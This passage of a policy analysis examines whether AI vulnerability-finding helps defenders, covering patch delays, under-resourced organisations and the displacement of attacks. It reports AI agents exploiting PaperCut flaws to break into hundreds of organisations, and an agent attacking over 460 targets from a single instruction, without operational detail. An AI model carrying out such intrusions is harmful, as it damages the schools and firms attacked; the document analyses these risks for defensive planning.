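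Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, because the patch changes the faulty part. AI models that read code well should make this comparison quicker. Anthropic follows the usual practice of withholding details for about 45 days after a patch comes out, but attackers can still study the patch during that time. If the number of exposed systems halves every 43 days, 48 percent would still be exposed on day 45, even if nobody had worked out the flaw by then. It is unclear from the OpenSSH attacks how much a patch reveals on its own, because the patch and the public explanation came out together.

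A patch can therefore make people who don't install it worse off for a while, by drawing attention to a flaw that attackers might never have found. This supports releasing patches no faster than people can install them, except when a flaw is already under attack. It is a poor reason to leave flaws unfixed, because attackers with similar models may find them anyway and exploit them before a patch exists. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain first. Experts who spoke to Axios agree, and think defenders will lag for two to three years.

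### Systems that wait for months or never get a patch

Most of the long delay comes from particular kinds of equipment. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws and found that the median repair time for office computers and similar devices was consistently under 14 days, but for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment it was 232 days. Network devices carry other systems' traffic, so patching them can cause an outage, and many must be patched by hand. Qualys chose flaws with well-documented attacks, so the set may be worse than average. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also found large differences between products. Development tools were repaired least often, but in nearly every category more than half of the affected systems remained unfixed.

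A factory may be able to update its control systems only when production stops. If production stops once a year and patches come out at random times, the average patch waits six months, and a factory has a 75 percent chance of still being exposed 90 days after a release. Finding flaws faster increases the number of patches waiting for the next stop but doesn't make that stop happen sooner.

Hospitals often can't change the software on scanners, pumps and other medical devices themselves and have to wait until the manufacturer has tested and approved an update. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A device can also outlast its manufacturer's support. If no patch will ever come, finding another flaw helps an attacker but doesn't let the hospital fix it. The hospital can still disconnect the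 device or restrict what it connects to.

Slow patching doesn't always lead to more break-ins through software vulnerabilities. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 38 percent of the manufacturing breaches in Verizon's data but only 20 percent of the healthcare breaches, compared with 31 percent overall. Attackers have other ways into a hospital, and many healthcare breaches begin with a mistake by staff. Estimating the risk to hospitals from patching delays alone would miss most of it.

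Replacing a method of encryption takes longer still. The news site The Record reported in December 2026 that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If AI helps uncover a weakness in a common method, every product that uses it will need a replacement method, including devices that store keys in hardware.

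Both ends of a connection also have to support the new method. If half of all machines have it and connections pair them at random, only a quarter of connections can use it. At 90 percent of machines, 81 percent of connections can. Operators then have to switch off the old method, or an attacker may be able to push two upgraded machines back to it. Switching it off cuts off everyone who hasn't upgraded. An attacker who has already copied encrypted messages can also wait and read them later, so the new method protects only what people send after the change. A discount based on ordinary patches would therefore greatly overstate how much defenders gain here.

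### Faster ways to protect a system

Phones, browsers and many office computers avoid most of the delay by installing updates automatically. The table shows how much difference that could make. It uses Qualys's medians for network equipment (232 days) and office computers (14 days) as half-lives, and assumes a half-life of one day for very prompt automatic updates.

| Half-life | Exposed after 9 hours | Exposed on day 4 | Exposed on day 90 |
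|---|---|---|---|
| 232 days | 99.9% | 99% | 76% |
| 43 days | 99% | 94% | 23% |
| 14 days | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| 1 day | 77% | 6% | Almost none |

If an attack comes on day 4, prompt automatic updates raise the discount from 0.06 to 0.94, so the defender keeps nearly all the benefit of the discovery. But if the attack comes after nine hours, more than three quarters of the machines are still exposed. Software makers could send updates to everyone at once, but they often start with a small group in case an update is faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024.

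Cloud services can be faster because the company that runs the software installs the patch itself, without waiting for customers to act. If it updates all its servers within six hours, an attacker who needs nine hours will find none of them exposed. For flaws in such a service, the discount could be close to 1. The same isn't true of settings that customers control. Verizon found that only 23 percent of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second login check) on their cloud accounts. It also found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

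Defenders can also protect a system before they patch it by blocking the traffic an attack needs, isolating the machine or turning off the faulty feature. For example, the OpenSSH attack works only where password logins are enabled, and an administrator can disable them without waiting for a maintenance period. If such measures protected 60 percent of unpatched systems by day 4, the share exposed would fall from 94 percent to about 38 percent. The protected machines would still appear as vulnerable in patching statistics, which therefore overstate the danger where temporary measures are common.

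Such measures have drawbacks, since somebody may need the feature or the connection. Most also require knowing about the flaw, so they come too late for the 29 percent of exploited flaws that attackers used before disclosure. Anthropic recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as multifactor authentication, stricter default settings and thorough activity logs.

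## Organisations that cannot make use of the tools

Multifactor authentication, strict settings and activity logs help only if someone sets them up and maintains them, and many organisations have nobody to do that. Suppose a primary school shares one technician with four other schools. If an AI model finds 50 flaws in the school's systems, the technician has 50 more jobs to do in the same working hours.

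### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, who had run IT security for part of a bank and for the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of money, staff, skill and authority below which an organisation can't protect itself adequately. In a post on Idoneous Security (2011), Nather describes an organisation whose only IT employee is too busy fixing faults and installing new systems to look after the old ones. It buys the cheapest software it can find and keeps its hardware until it breaks. Nather also checked what $2,000 would buy, which is a lot for many such organisations to spend on security, and found mostly firewalls, antivirus software and scanners that find problems the organisation can't afford to fix. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities is a much better scanner, but the organisation still can't afford to fix what it finds.

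In Nather's account, four shortages push organisations below the cybersecurity poverty line. Levy's *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* discusses each in turn. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical free AI security tool.

| Shortage | What the organisation can't do | What happens to the free AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for staff, products or services | The repairs it recommends still cost money |
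| Expertise | Choose, set up and run a product | Nobody can tell which warnings matter |
| Capability | Make the change, for instance because another company runs its network | It finds flaws that only the other company can fix |
| Influence | Get suppliers or its own leaders to change their practices | The supplier ignores the report |

A shortage of just one of the four resources can be enough to stop an organisation from using the tools. Levy points out that an organisation with money but no expertise buys tools it doesn't use, while experts without capability can't carry out their own advice. The four resources work rather like Hirshleifer's dikes, where the lowest one determines whether the island floods. An AI model that supplies cheap expertise could therefore transform an organisation that lacked only expertise, but do very little for one that can't get its supplier to respond.

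Large organisations can also be below the line. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) includes large companies with thin profit margins, and hospitals and airlines that put safety far ahead of security. It also cites a 2019 US Senate report that found severe underinvestment at eight federal agencies. Local government is a common case. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that state and local agencies with few resources run some of America's water systems and power distribution.

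The number of organisations below the line is hard to estimate. Levy, who works for the security company Sophos, estimates that fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses employ a chief information security officer. That is about one in 10,000, but the figure overstates the problem because businesses such as cafés don't need such an officer. Herr and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 36 percent of small and medium British businesses placed themselves below the line, and a 2017 estimate that up to 75 percent of the healthcare industry was below it.

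Asking organisations to judge themselves probably undercounts those that cannot make use of the tools. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) examined 130 firms and found that firms felt adequately protected but lacked the expertise to know what threatened them.

### What an average conceals

Suppose an industry of 1,000 organisations suffers 100 break-ins a year, spread evenly. If an AI model makes each organisation twice as hard to break into, break-ins fall to 50. But the average uplift would also be two if the model made 100 organisations eleven times as hard to break into and did nothing for the other 900. Those 100 would suffer about one break-in a year between them instead of ten, and the other 900 would still suffer 90.

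| Who gets the defensive help | Average defensive uplift | Break-ins if attempts stay the same | Break-ins if attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 100 | 200 |
| All 1,000 organisations | Twofold | 50 | 100 |
| Only 100 organisations | Twofold | 91 | 182 |

An assessor using symmetric crediting would offset the doubled attempts against the twofold defensive uplift and record no change, whether all 1,000 organisations get the help or only 100 do. That is correct in the first case, but in the second, break-ins rise by 82 percent.

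The mistake is to average how much stronger the defenders become instead of how much their risk falls. Doubling an organisation's strength halves its risk, and further improvement can only reduce the half that is left. The average reduction in risk is 50 percent when every organisation gets the help but only 9 percent when 100 do, so an assessor who averaged the reductions in risk would notice the difference.

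Even the average reduction in risk is misleading if the organisations that get the help were already safe. Suppose those 100 organisations suffered only one of the original 100 break-ins between them. The average reduction is still 9 percent, but the industry's total number of break-ins falls by less than 1 percent.

Counting break-ins leaves out how much harm each one causes. If one of the strong 100 makes software that the other 900 use, protecting it is worth far more than preventing one break-in. Weak organisations can also endanger strong ones. Herr and colleagues describe how a break-in at a small heating and air-conditioning contractor gave attackers a way into the retailer Target, where they stole millions of customers' credit card details.

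### Trailing-edge organisations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that the debate over whether AI favors attack or defense has little bearing on most companies. The debate assumes that defenders invest more as the threat grows, and many don't. What the paper calls leading-edge organisations are willing to take responsibility for security and can improve it quickly enough to matter. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, staff security poorly and install patches late. Some are stuck, while others have made a fairly reasonable bet that nobody will bother to attack them.

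The main example, the American credit agency Equifax, had the money to fix its security problems and knew what they were, but failed to fix them. It had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, one of which had found eight serious deficiencies in how it handled patches. In March 2017, Equifax patched a newly announced flaw within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Two executives had shared responsibility for security and operations, and their teams communicated badly.

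Murphy and Stone use a 2025 British government survey to show how common such gaps are. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the previous year. The 32 percent figure may understate how many small firms update promptly, since a shop whose laptops update themselves might never write a policy about it.

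Murphy and Stone argue that most of these organisations escaped serious attack because attackers were short of labour, so there were more vulnerable companies than they had time to attack. People had to choose a target, adapt the attack to it and find their way around once inside. Few people had the skills, and many of those could earn a comfortable living in an ordinary software job. The risk of arrest discouraged others.

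AI weakens all of these protections. Agents ease attackers' shortage of labor and skill. They may also make culprits harder to identify, because investigators often recognise a group by its reused code or working hours, and an agent can write new code and work around the clock. This last point is the most speculative, and Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually.

The Microsoft report on attacks that never happen argued instead that most people aren't attacked because attacking them isn't profitable. If labor was the main limit, losses should rise roughly in line with the number of attacks that AI makes possible. But if most victims have little worth stealing, criminals could break into many more of them without earning much more, though the victims would still have to clean up afterwards.

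For trailing-edge companies, Murphy and Stone recommend five first steps:

- give one senior person the authority to order security changes;
- keep a complete list of the organisation's systems;
- measure how long patches take to reach all of them;
- check suppliers' security records before buying from them;
- use AI tools to review the organisation's own code.

This advice would have suited Equifax very well, but it is much less suited to a village school, which writes no code and has little choice of supplier. For such organisations, Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidise security services or provide them directly, beginning with audits. An audit alone, like Nather's scanners, would find problems without fixing them, so the subsidy would have to pay for repairs too. Murphy and Stone also propose that people should be able to sue companies that lose their data through negligence,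 but they concede that small firms may not respond to a legal risk they have never heard of.

### Recent figures from Britain

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, conducted between August and December 2025, found that most of the businesses and charities surveyed had basic technical protections, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. Planning was much less common. Only about 30 percent had carried out a risk assessment, and 25 percent of businesses and 19 percent of charities had a formal incident response plan. Just 15 percent of businesses were reviewing the risks from their immediate suppliers, the kind of check that might have helped Target.

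The surge that Murphy and Stone predicted had not reached British businesses by then. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Education Sector Faces Surge in Cyber Breaches Despite Stable National Threat Levels*, 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier. The figure for charities was 28 percent, down from 30. It may be lower than the figure for businesses partly because charities are worse at detecting attacks.

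Education was the exception, with breaches rising. The survey included 273 primary schools and 222 secondary schools but only 33 further education colleges, so one more victim would raise the colleges' figure by 3 percentage points. All of these figures predate the AI-driven attacks of late 2026.

### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, 2026, PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, released emergency patches for two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, someone else began using AI to exploit the flaws on a much larger scale. The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to watch attackers, describes the campaign in *Agents Gone Wild* and attributes it to an attacker who probably speaks Russian.

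*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. AI agents then did most of the work, at one point getting into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By September 9, GreyNoise had counted at least 440 compromised copies of PaperCut at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Of those organisations, 204 were in education.

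The attacker hadn't chosen these victims individually. The instructions listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into organisations in several of them. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument. A school that had been safe because nobody would spend a day attacking it lost that protection once an agent could attack it in minutes. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the attacker didn't need access to the restricted American models.

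The agents collected login details from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12. At one of these, an American high school, the takeover took seven minutes. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) reports that at others, days passed between the break-in and the takeover because the attacker did nothing. The attacker may have had more victims than time to deal with them, in which case AI had moved the labor shortage to a later step instead of ending it.

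The list of victims has several possible explanations. GreyNoise thinks education appears so often because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities, so the figures aren't evidence that attackers prefer them. The victims also may not have been slow to install patches. On August 28, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) listed versions before the second emergency release as vulnerable. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre later listed every version before a third release, which came out on September 1. A school that installed the second release immediately may therefore still have been vulnerable when the agents arrived.

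GreyNoise's count also doesn't show what share of the targeted systems withstood the attack. If the agents tried 500 systems, 440 successes would be alarming, but if they tried 50,000, most defenders did well. To estimate how much AI helped the attacker, an assessor would need to know how far the same person could have got with ordinary scripts, since worms such as WannaCry spread widely without AI. The actual effect is uncertain too, because GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

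### Who gets defensive AI

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. It later widened access to security teams it had vetted, but organisations below the security poverty line usually have no security team.

Starting with strong organisations makes sense because a large software maker's fixes also protect its customers. But those fixes don't address a school's weak passwords or forgotten server. By autumn, anyone could buy models more capable than the one Anthropic had restricted in April, although their safeguards may block some security work. Having nobody to put a model to use has become a bigger obstacle than being denied access.

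Weaker organisations have received other kinds of help, mostly people and services. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes a 100-day program that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began on September 3 for "cyber-poor" operators of water, power and emergency care. About 100 people joined the opening call. Ellis thinks most of the solutions will come from engineering rather than cybersecurity. For example, a mechanical limit on a pump needs no patching and still works after an intruder has taken over the computer that controls the pump.

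The University of Texas at Austin runs a shared security center that scans systems and helps respond to incidents for public universities and state agencies across Texas. The US government has also provided funding, including about $1 billion over four years for state and local governments, according to Herr and colleagues. These grants required recipients to contribute matching funds, so the poorest towns may have had the most trouble using them.

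### How AI could help weak defenders most

Small organisations may still gain more from AI than large ones, because they have less to defend. A dental practice might have eight laptops, an email account and an online booking service. It has no committee to approve changes, and its owner can agree to automatic updates in a minute. The owner also has more to learn from an AI adviser than a bank's security team does. In the RAND trial of attack skills, novices seemed to gain more from AI than technical participants did. If defence follows the same pattern, AI will narrow the security gap between the dental practice and the bank.

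The dentist doesn't need to run the AI, because a supplier can run it for many customers. Suppose a security analyst costs $150,000 a year and can look after 30 small organisations. Each has to pay $5,000 a year, far more than Nather's $2,000. If AI allows the analyst to look after 300, the cost per customer falls to $500 plus the cost of running the AI. Levy describes such a service, in which AI agents sort through alarms in seconds, supervised by analysts who have seen attacks on many other customers. Sophos sells such services, so Levy has a commercial interest in the argument, but spreading an expert's cost over more customers would work for any supplier.

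Cloud services can relieve organisations of some security tasks, because the provider installs the patches. PaperCut sells both a cloud version and software that customers run on their own servers, and the Canadian notice listed only the self-hosted software as vulnerable. Schools using the cloud version apparently had nothing to patch.

Secure defaults, the protective settings that a product arrives with, require even less from the customer. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a campaign in which an AI agent went after more than 460 targets following a single human instruction, but didn't get into any of them by itself. The systems it tried to exploit had automatic login turned off or required users to identify themselves. The human operator had attacked the only three confirmed victims by hand. The researchers who investigated warned that the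 agent had failed narrowly and that weaker default settings would have let it in. Still, an ordinary setting stopped a fairly capable attacker, and a manufacturer can turn that setting on for a customer who has no money, staff or expertise.

The potential gains are large because weak organisations can improve so much. In the invented industry where 900 weak organisations suffer 99 of the 100 break-ins each year, making them twice as hard to break into would prevent about 50 break-ins a year, while making the other 100 organisations impossible to break into would prevent one.

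This reply is strong, and probably right about organisations that use mostly new, standard products, but it is less convincing for those with older systems. Nather observed that untangling old systems can double the cost of moving to a new one, which keeps organisations in security poverty even when they know of a better arrangement. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* predicts that AI will eventually make new software much more secure, but adds that many existing systems can't receive patches and many others never do.

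Relying on outside experts also carries risks. Nather warned that organisations below the line hand over decisions about risk that they should make themselves. A provider with 300 customers may protect each of them better than they could protect themselves, but an intruder who takes over the provider might reach all 300. An AI agent that makes changes for a school could lock out its staff, and the school may have nobody who knows how to undo the mistake.

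Suppliers don't always have a reason to help, either. Nather called in 2011 for companies to deliver products already secured. Herr and colleagues were still asking for this in 2022, urging large technology companies to supply the most secure versions of their products at no extra cost, or to cover the cost for smaller customers. Moving to the cloud won't help much if the important security features cost more than the customer can afford. AI may make those features cheaper to provide, but a company that earns money from them may prefer to keep charging. Levy himself warns that AI could widen the gap if suppliers keep selling mainly to organisations that are already well protected.

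### Evidence that weak defenders are catching up

A rise in the practices that the British surveys track, especially among the smallest organisations, would be evidence that AI is making security easier. Sales of AI security products would be poor evidence, since unused tools are part of the problem. If AI is having this effect, many more than 40 percent of businesses should be using two-factor authentication within a year or two, and many more than 25 percent should have a plan for responding to incidents. A plan is weaker evidence than two-factor authentication, because an AI model can write one in seconds and the business may never read it.

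The most important evidence would be that weak organisations had fewer successful attacks and smaller losses than they would have had without the AI service. A government could measure this by offering a managed service to schools in random order. If 400 schools applied and 200 could join in the first year, the other 200 would be a fair comparison group. Researchers would need to count lost teaching days or repair costs as well as reported breaches, because a school with better monitoring notices more attacks and could report more breaches even as it became safer.

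The next campaign like the one against PaperCut could provide evidence sooner if investigators published the number of systems that withstood the attack. They could then compare customers with managed protection to similar customers without it, and small organisations to large ones. If AI were helping the weakest most, the share of small organisations that attackers broke into should fall faster from one campaign to the next than the share of large ones.

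## When protection sends attackers to other targets

Suppose a town has ten schools, and six of them sign up for an AI security service that stops every attack on them. A gang that used to attack all ten now has more time to attack the other four. The service works for its six customers, but the town as a whole may be only slightly safer.

Displacement occurs when attacks move from protected targets to less protected ones. Protecting some targets can also reduce attacks on unprotected ones, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. An assessor who measures a model's defensive benefit as the number of attacks its users block ignores both effects.

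### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose attackers strike all targets equally often, and a defense blocks every attack on a share s of them. A fraction d of the blocked attacks moves to unprotected targets, and each moved attack does w times the usual harm. The defense removes a share s of the total harm, and the moved attacks put s × d × w of it back. Total harm therefore falls by

s(1 − dw)

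Suppose 100 attacks a year each do one unit of harm, and 60 percent of the targets are protected. If half of the 60 blocked attacks move to unprotected targets and each does 1.5 times the usual harm, those 30 attacks do 45 units of harm. Total harm falls from 100 units to 85. Attacks on protected owners stop, while harm to everyone else rises from 40 units to 85.

The discount here is 1 − dw, or 0.25, because only a quarter of the harm that owners avoid is eliminated. If dw is greater than 1, the defense increases total harm. For example, if 80 percent of blocked attacks moved to other targets instead of half, total harm would rise by 12 percent.

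A moved attack may do more harm than usual, even though attackers presumably tried their favorite targets first. A gang that gives up on a bank and locks a hospital's computers instead may collect a smaller ransom but do far more damage. The attackers who move may also be more skilled than those already attacking weak targets. If neither is true and w is only 0.5, total harm in the example falls by 45 percent.

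The fraction that moves should also shrink as protection spreads, because there are fewer places left to go. Suppose each blocked attacker tries one more target at random and gives up if that one has protection too. The fraction that moves is then 1 − s. With w still at 1.5, the result depends heavily on how far protection has spread:

| Share of targets protected | Share of blocked attacks that move | Change in total harm |
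|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Up 4% |
| 40% | 60% | Down 4% |
| 60% | 40% | Down 24% |
| 80% | 20% | Down 56% |
| 100% | None | Down 100% |

Protecting the first fifth of targets slightly increases total harm, while protecting the last fifth removes 44 percent of the original harm. An assessor who studied an AI defense soon after its launch could therefore badly underestimate its later benefit, if it eventually reaches nearly everyone.

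### Evidence from crime prevention

Criminals who are blocked from one target do not always move to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with better locks, instead of trying to change the criminal. They concluded that displacement is the exception and that, when it happens, it is usually smaller than the gains from prevention.

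Evaluators had looked for displacement or diffusion 572 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by where they looked:

| Where crime might have moved | Number of checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby places | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Other kinds of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Other targets | 80 | 33% | 24% |
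| Other methods | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Other times | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All checks | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The even totals are less reassuring for computer security because diffusion was common mainly in nearby places, where a burglar may not know exactly where the extra patrols or cameras end. Excluding checks of nearby places, evaluators found displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. An attacker on the internet doesn't care how far apart two victims are, so the row for other targets is probably the closest match, and displacement was more common than diffusion in that row.

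These percentages count how often evaluators saw any displacement, so 26 percent isn't an estimate of d. Better evidence on d comes from 13 studies that compared the crimes that moved to nearby places with the crimes prevented. On average the projects still did good, which means that dw in the formula was below 1. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the 102 evaluations had designs too weak to settle the question. It also says that evaluators may miss displacement when offenders switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

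Whether offenders move to another target depends on their motivation, what they already know how to do and what other opportunities they have. People who steal for money are more likely to look for another target that pays as well, and career criminals are more likely to than opportunists. Offenders tend to stay with familiar places and methods. A ransomware gang is likely to move because it wants money, its method works on any organisation with the same weakness, and thousands of organisations have that weakness.

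Even so, criminals who want money don't always turn to another crime when one becomes harder. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell, with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other robberies. Robbing a bank takes different skills and more nerve than robbing someone at a cash machine. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced check fraud, and there was no sign that offenders had turned to other crimes.

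Other attackers have little reason to switch targets. Lohn includes spies, activists and insiders among the people who attack computer systems. An employee with a grudge wants to sabotage a particular employer, and a spy who wants the plans for a particular aircraft won't find them at an unrelated company, though the spy may try the aircraft maker's suppliers.

Payment cards are the best-known case of displaced fraud. When British banks moved from magnetic stripes to chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, counterfeit cards became much harder to use in British shops. Fraud grew online and over the phone, where purchases don't use the chip. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of that increase would have happened anyway.

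Criminals also lose time when they have to move. In November 2008, other networks cut off McColo, an American hosting company whose servers controlled several large spam operations. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once and took months to recover. The spammers found new hosts, but the public still benefited from the messages they couldn't send in the meantime. AI agents may shrink such gains if they can rebuild a criminal's servers and tools in hours.

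It is harder to tell whether better security at large firms has pushed criminals toward small ones, because small firms often don't report attacks and criminals have changed their methods for other reasons over the same years.

### Visible and hidden protection

Two studies of Lojack, a car tracker, one in the United States and one in Mexico, show that whether protecting some cars sends thieves to others depends heavily on what the thieves can see. Lojack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards. An installer hides it somewhere in the car, and it transmits only after the owner reports a theft and the company or the police switch it on.

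In the United States, cars with a Lojack tracker carried no sticker, so thieves couldn't tell which ones had it. The tracker therefore didn't make a car less likely to be stolen than the one parked next to it, and any fall in thefts benefited all car owners. Ayres and Levitt measured that benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), gives an estimate that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. After Lojack arrived, thefts fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other influences may have contributed to these declines, but rates of other crimes hardly changed, which counts against both a general fall in crime and a switch by car thieves to other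 crimes.

Besides deterring thieves, the trackers helped police recover cars and make arrests. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had a tracker, compared with about 60 percent of all stolen cars, and the arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles, police also followed the signals to 53 workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts.

In Mexico, the company at first sold Lojack only to Ford, which fitted it to certain new models in four states and advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48 percent, preventing about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, so roughly 18 percent of the prevented thefts had moved there. Thefts of other models did not clearly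 rise, perhaps because many thieves were supplying parts for particular cars. Similarly, a criminal with an exploit for one product will look for other owners of that product.

The 18 percent estimate is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro estimated that nearly all the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states. If a stolen car does the same harm everywhere, the discount would be 0.82 under the later estimate and close to zero under the earlier one. The later estimate is the published one and deserves more weight, but the large difference between them is a reason not to apply either to cybersecurity.

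The draft also reports that thieves avoided older cars of the protected models just as much as new ones. Owners got the tracking service free for a year and then had to pay, so coverage fell from 100 percent when the cars were new to about 40 percent two years later. Thieves could see the model but not whether its owner had paid, and that seems to have been enough to deter them.

Displacement also biases comparisons between protected and unprotected targets. If attackers move from the protected group to the comparison group, the comparison group is attacked more than it otherwise would be, and the defense looks better than it is. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared theft rates before and after the trackers arrived instead of comparing protected states with unprotected ones. A trial that compared 200 schools given a security service with 200 others would have the same problem, though the bias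 would be small if attackers could spread the extra attacks over thousands of schools outside the trial. Security companies' statistics on how rarely their own customers suffer break-ins have a similar weakness, because a displaced attack looks the same as a prevented one.

### Why most weak targets escape attack

Attackers don't always move to the weakest target. If they did, people with very weak passwords would be hacked constantly, and most aren't. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, because the attacker can't see in advance who is careless or who has money.

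Suppose that trying a list of common passwords on a million accounts costs $10,000. The attack opens one account in 1,000 and takes an average of $15 from each, for a total of $15,000 and a profit of $5,000. If 400 of those 1,000 users then choose better passwords, the same attack takes only $9,000 and loses money. Attackers give it up, and the other 600 users are safe without having done anything. This diffusion of benefits happens because attackers can't tell which users have common passwords. An attacker with a list of the 600 could reach them for a few dollars and take $9,000.

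If the 999,000 users who already had good passwords had chosen even stronger ones, nothing would have changed. A defensive tool that mainly reaches careful people therefore does little to protect careless ones, even under these favorable conditions.

The bank can do more to deter attackers than any of its customers can. If its fraud checks stop half of the thefts, the original attack yields $7,500 and isn't worth attempting against anyone. Attackers also reduce each other's takings. If ten of them try the same password list, they open the same 1,000 accounts and have to split the money. Ten criminals who rent the same AI model may likewise find the same victims, and together they could take much less than ten times what one would take alone.

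Florêncio and Herley limit their explanation to strangers who attack ordinary internet users for money. It doesn't cover spies, vandals or attackers who target a particular person. It also fits companies less well than consumers, since a company's size and business are usually public.

Many attacks need some work on each victim. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* examines how hard it is to choose whom to attack in these cases. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Doctors reading mammograms, after decades of practice, manage a ratio of about 15. If defenders protect half of the worthwhile targets in a way that attackers can't see, the required ratio doubles to 1,000, and the unprotected half become harder to find.

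### What changes when attacks are cheap

AI weakens this accidental protection by making attacks cheaper and by helping attackers tell targets apart. If an agent can run the password attack for $1,000 instead of $10,000, the attack becomes profitable again even after the 400 users have improved, and the 600 who were relying on them lose their protection. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs value to be concentrated in a few of them and needs to be able to see which ones. An agent can read thousands of company websites and pick out the promising ones. Zhuo and colleagues expect that agents inside a system will also read its documents and images to work out what is worth taking.

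*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues, as Murphy and Stone do, that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected small firms. If that expertise becomes easy to get, small firms become viable targets whether or not anyone protects the more valuable ones.

Displacement matters when attackers lack the labor to attack every target. Suppose attackers can manage only 100 attacks a year in an industry of 1,000 organisations, and protection reaches 600 of the organisations. By the earlier figures, harm falls from 100 to 85. If AI agents then let the attackers attack all 1,000, they will attack the 400 unprotected organisations whether or not the others are protected. Protection therefore displaces no attacks, and d is zero.

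| | Nobody protected | 600 of 1,000 protected |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can manage 100 organisations a year | 100 | 85 |
| Attackers can manage all 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

Protection now prevents 600 units of harm instead of 15, and its discount factor rises from 0.25 to 1. To that extent, cheap attacks weaken the objection to giving defenders full credit. But when an industry moves from neither side using AI to both sides using it, harm rises from 100 units to 400. Protection would have to reach 900 organisations to bring harm back to 100.

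Herley points out that attacks will never be entirely free. If they were, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is. Mass attacks are also hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competitors.

More important, AI may only move the labor shortage to a later step, as it may have done in the PaperCut campaign. Suppose a gang has broken into 400 organisations but has only enough people to extort 100 of them. If a defensive tool had kept it out of 50, those 50 would have saved the cost of cleaning up, but the gang would still have extorted 100 of the remaining 350. The extortion would be fully displaced to other organisations, even though the break-ins would not be displaced at all. An assessor who saw attackers hitting everyone at once and concluded that displacement no longer mattered would overestimate how much extortion the tool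 prevents.

### Which AI defenses attackers can see

The car studies suggest asking, for any AI defense, whether attackers can tell who has it. The table gives the likely answer for some common defenses.

| AI defense | Can attackers tell who has it? | Likely effect on other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching of servers that face the internet | Usually, from the version number or by trying an exploit | Attackers go to owners who haven't patched |
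| Finding and closing weak logins | Yes, as soon as a login fails | Attackers try the next organisation |
| Monitoring inside a network | Not until they are inside | May deter attacks on everyone if detection is costly to the attacker |
| Decoy systems and accounts | Not easily | Waste effort that would have gone into real targets |
| Fraud checks at a bank or payment company | Only by triggering them | Make attacks on all its customers less profitable |
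| Repairs to a widely used program | Yes, but every user can have them | Protect everyone who installs them |

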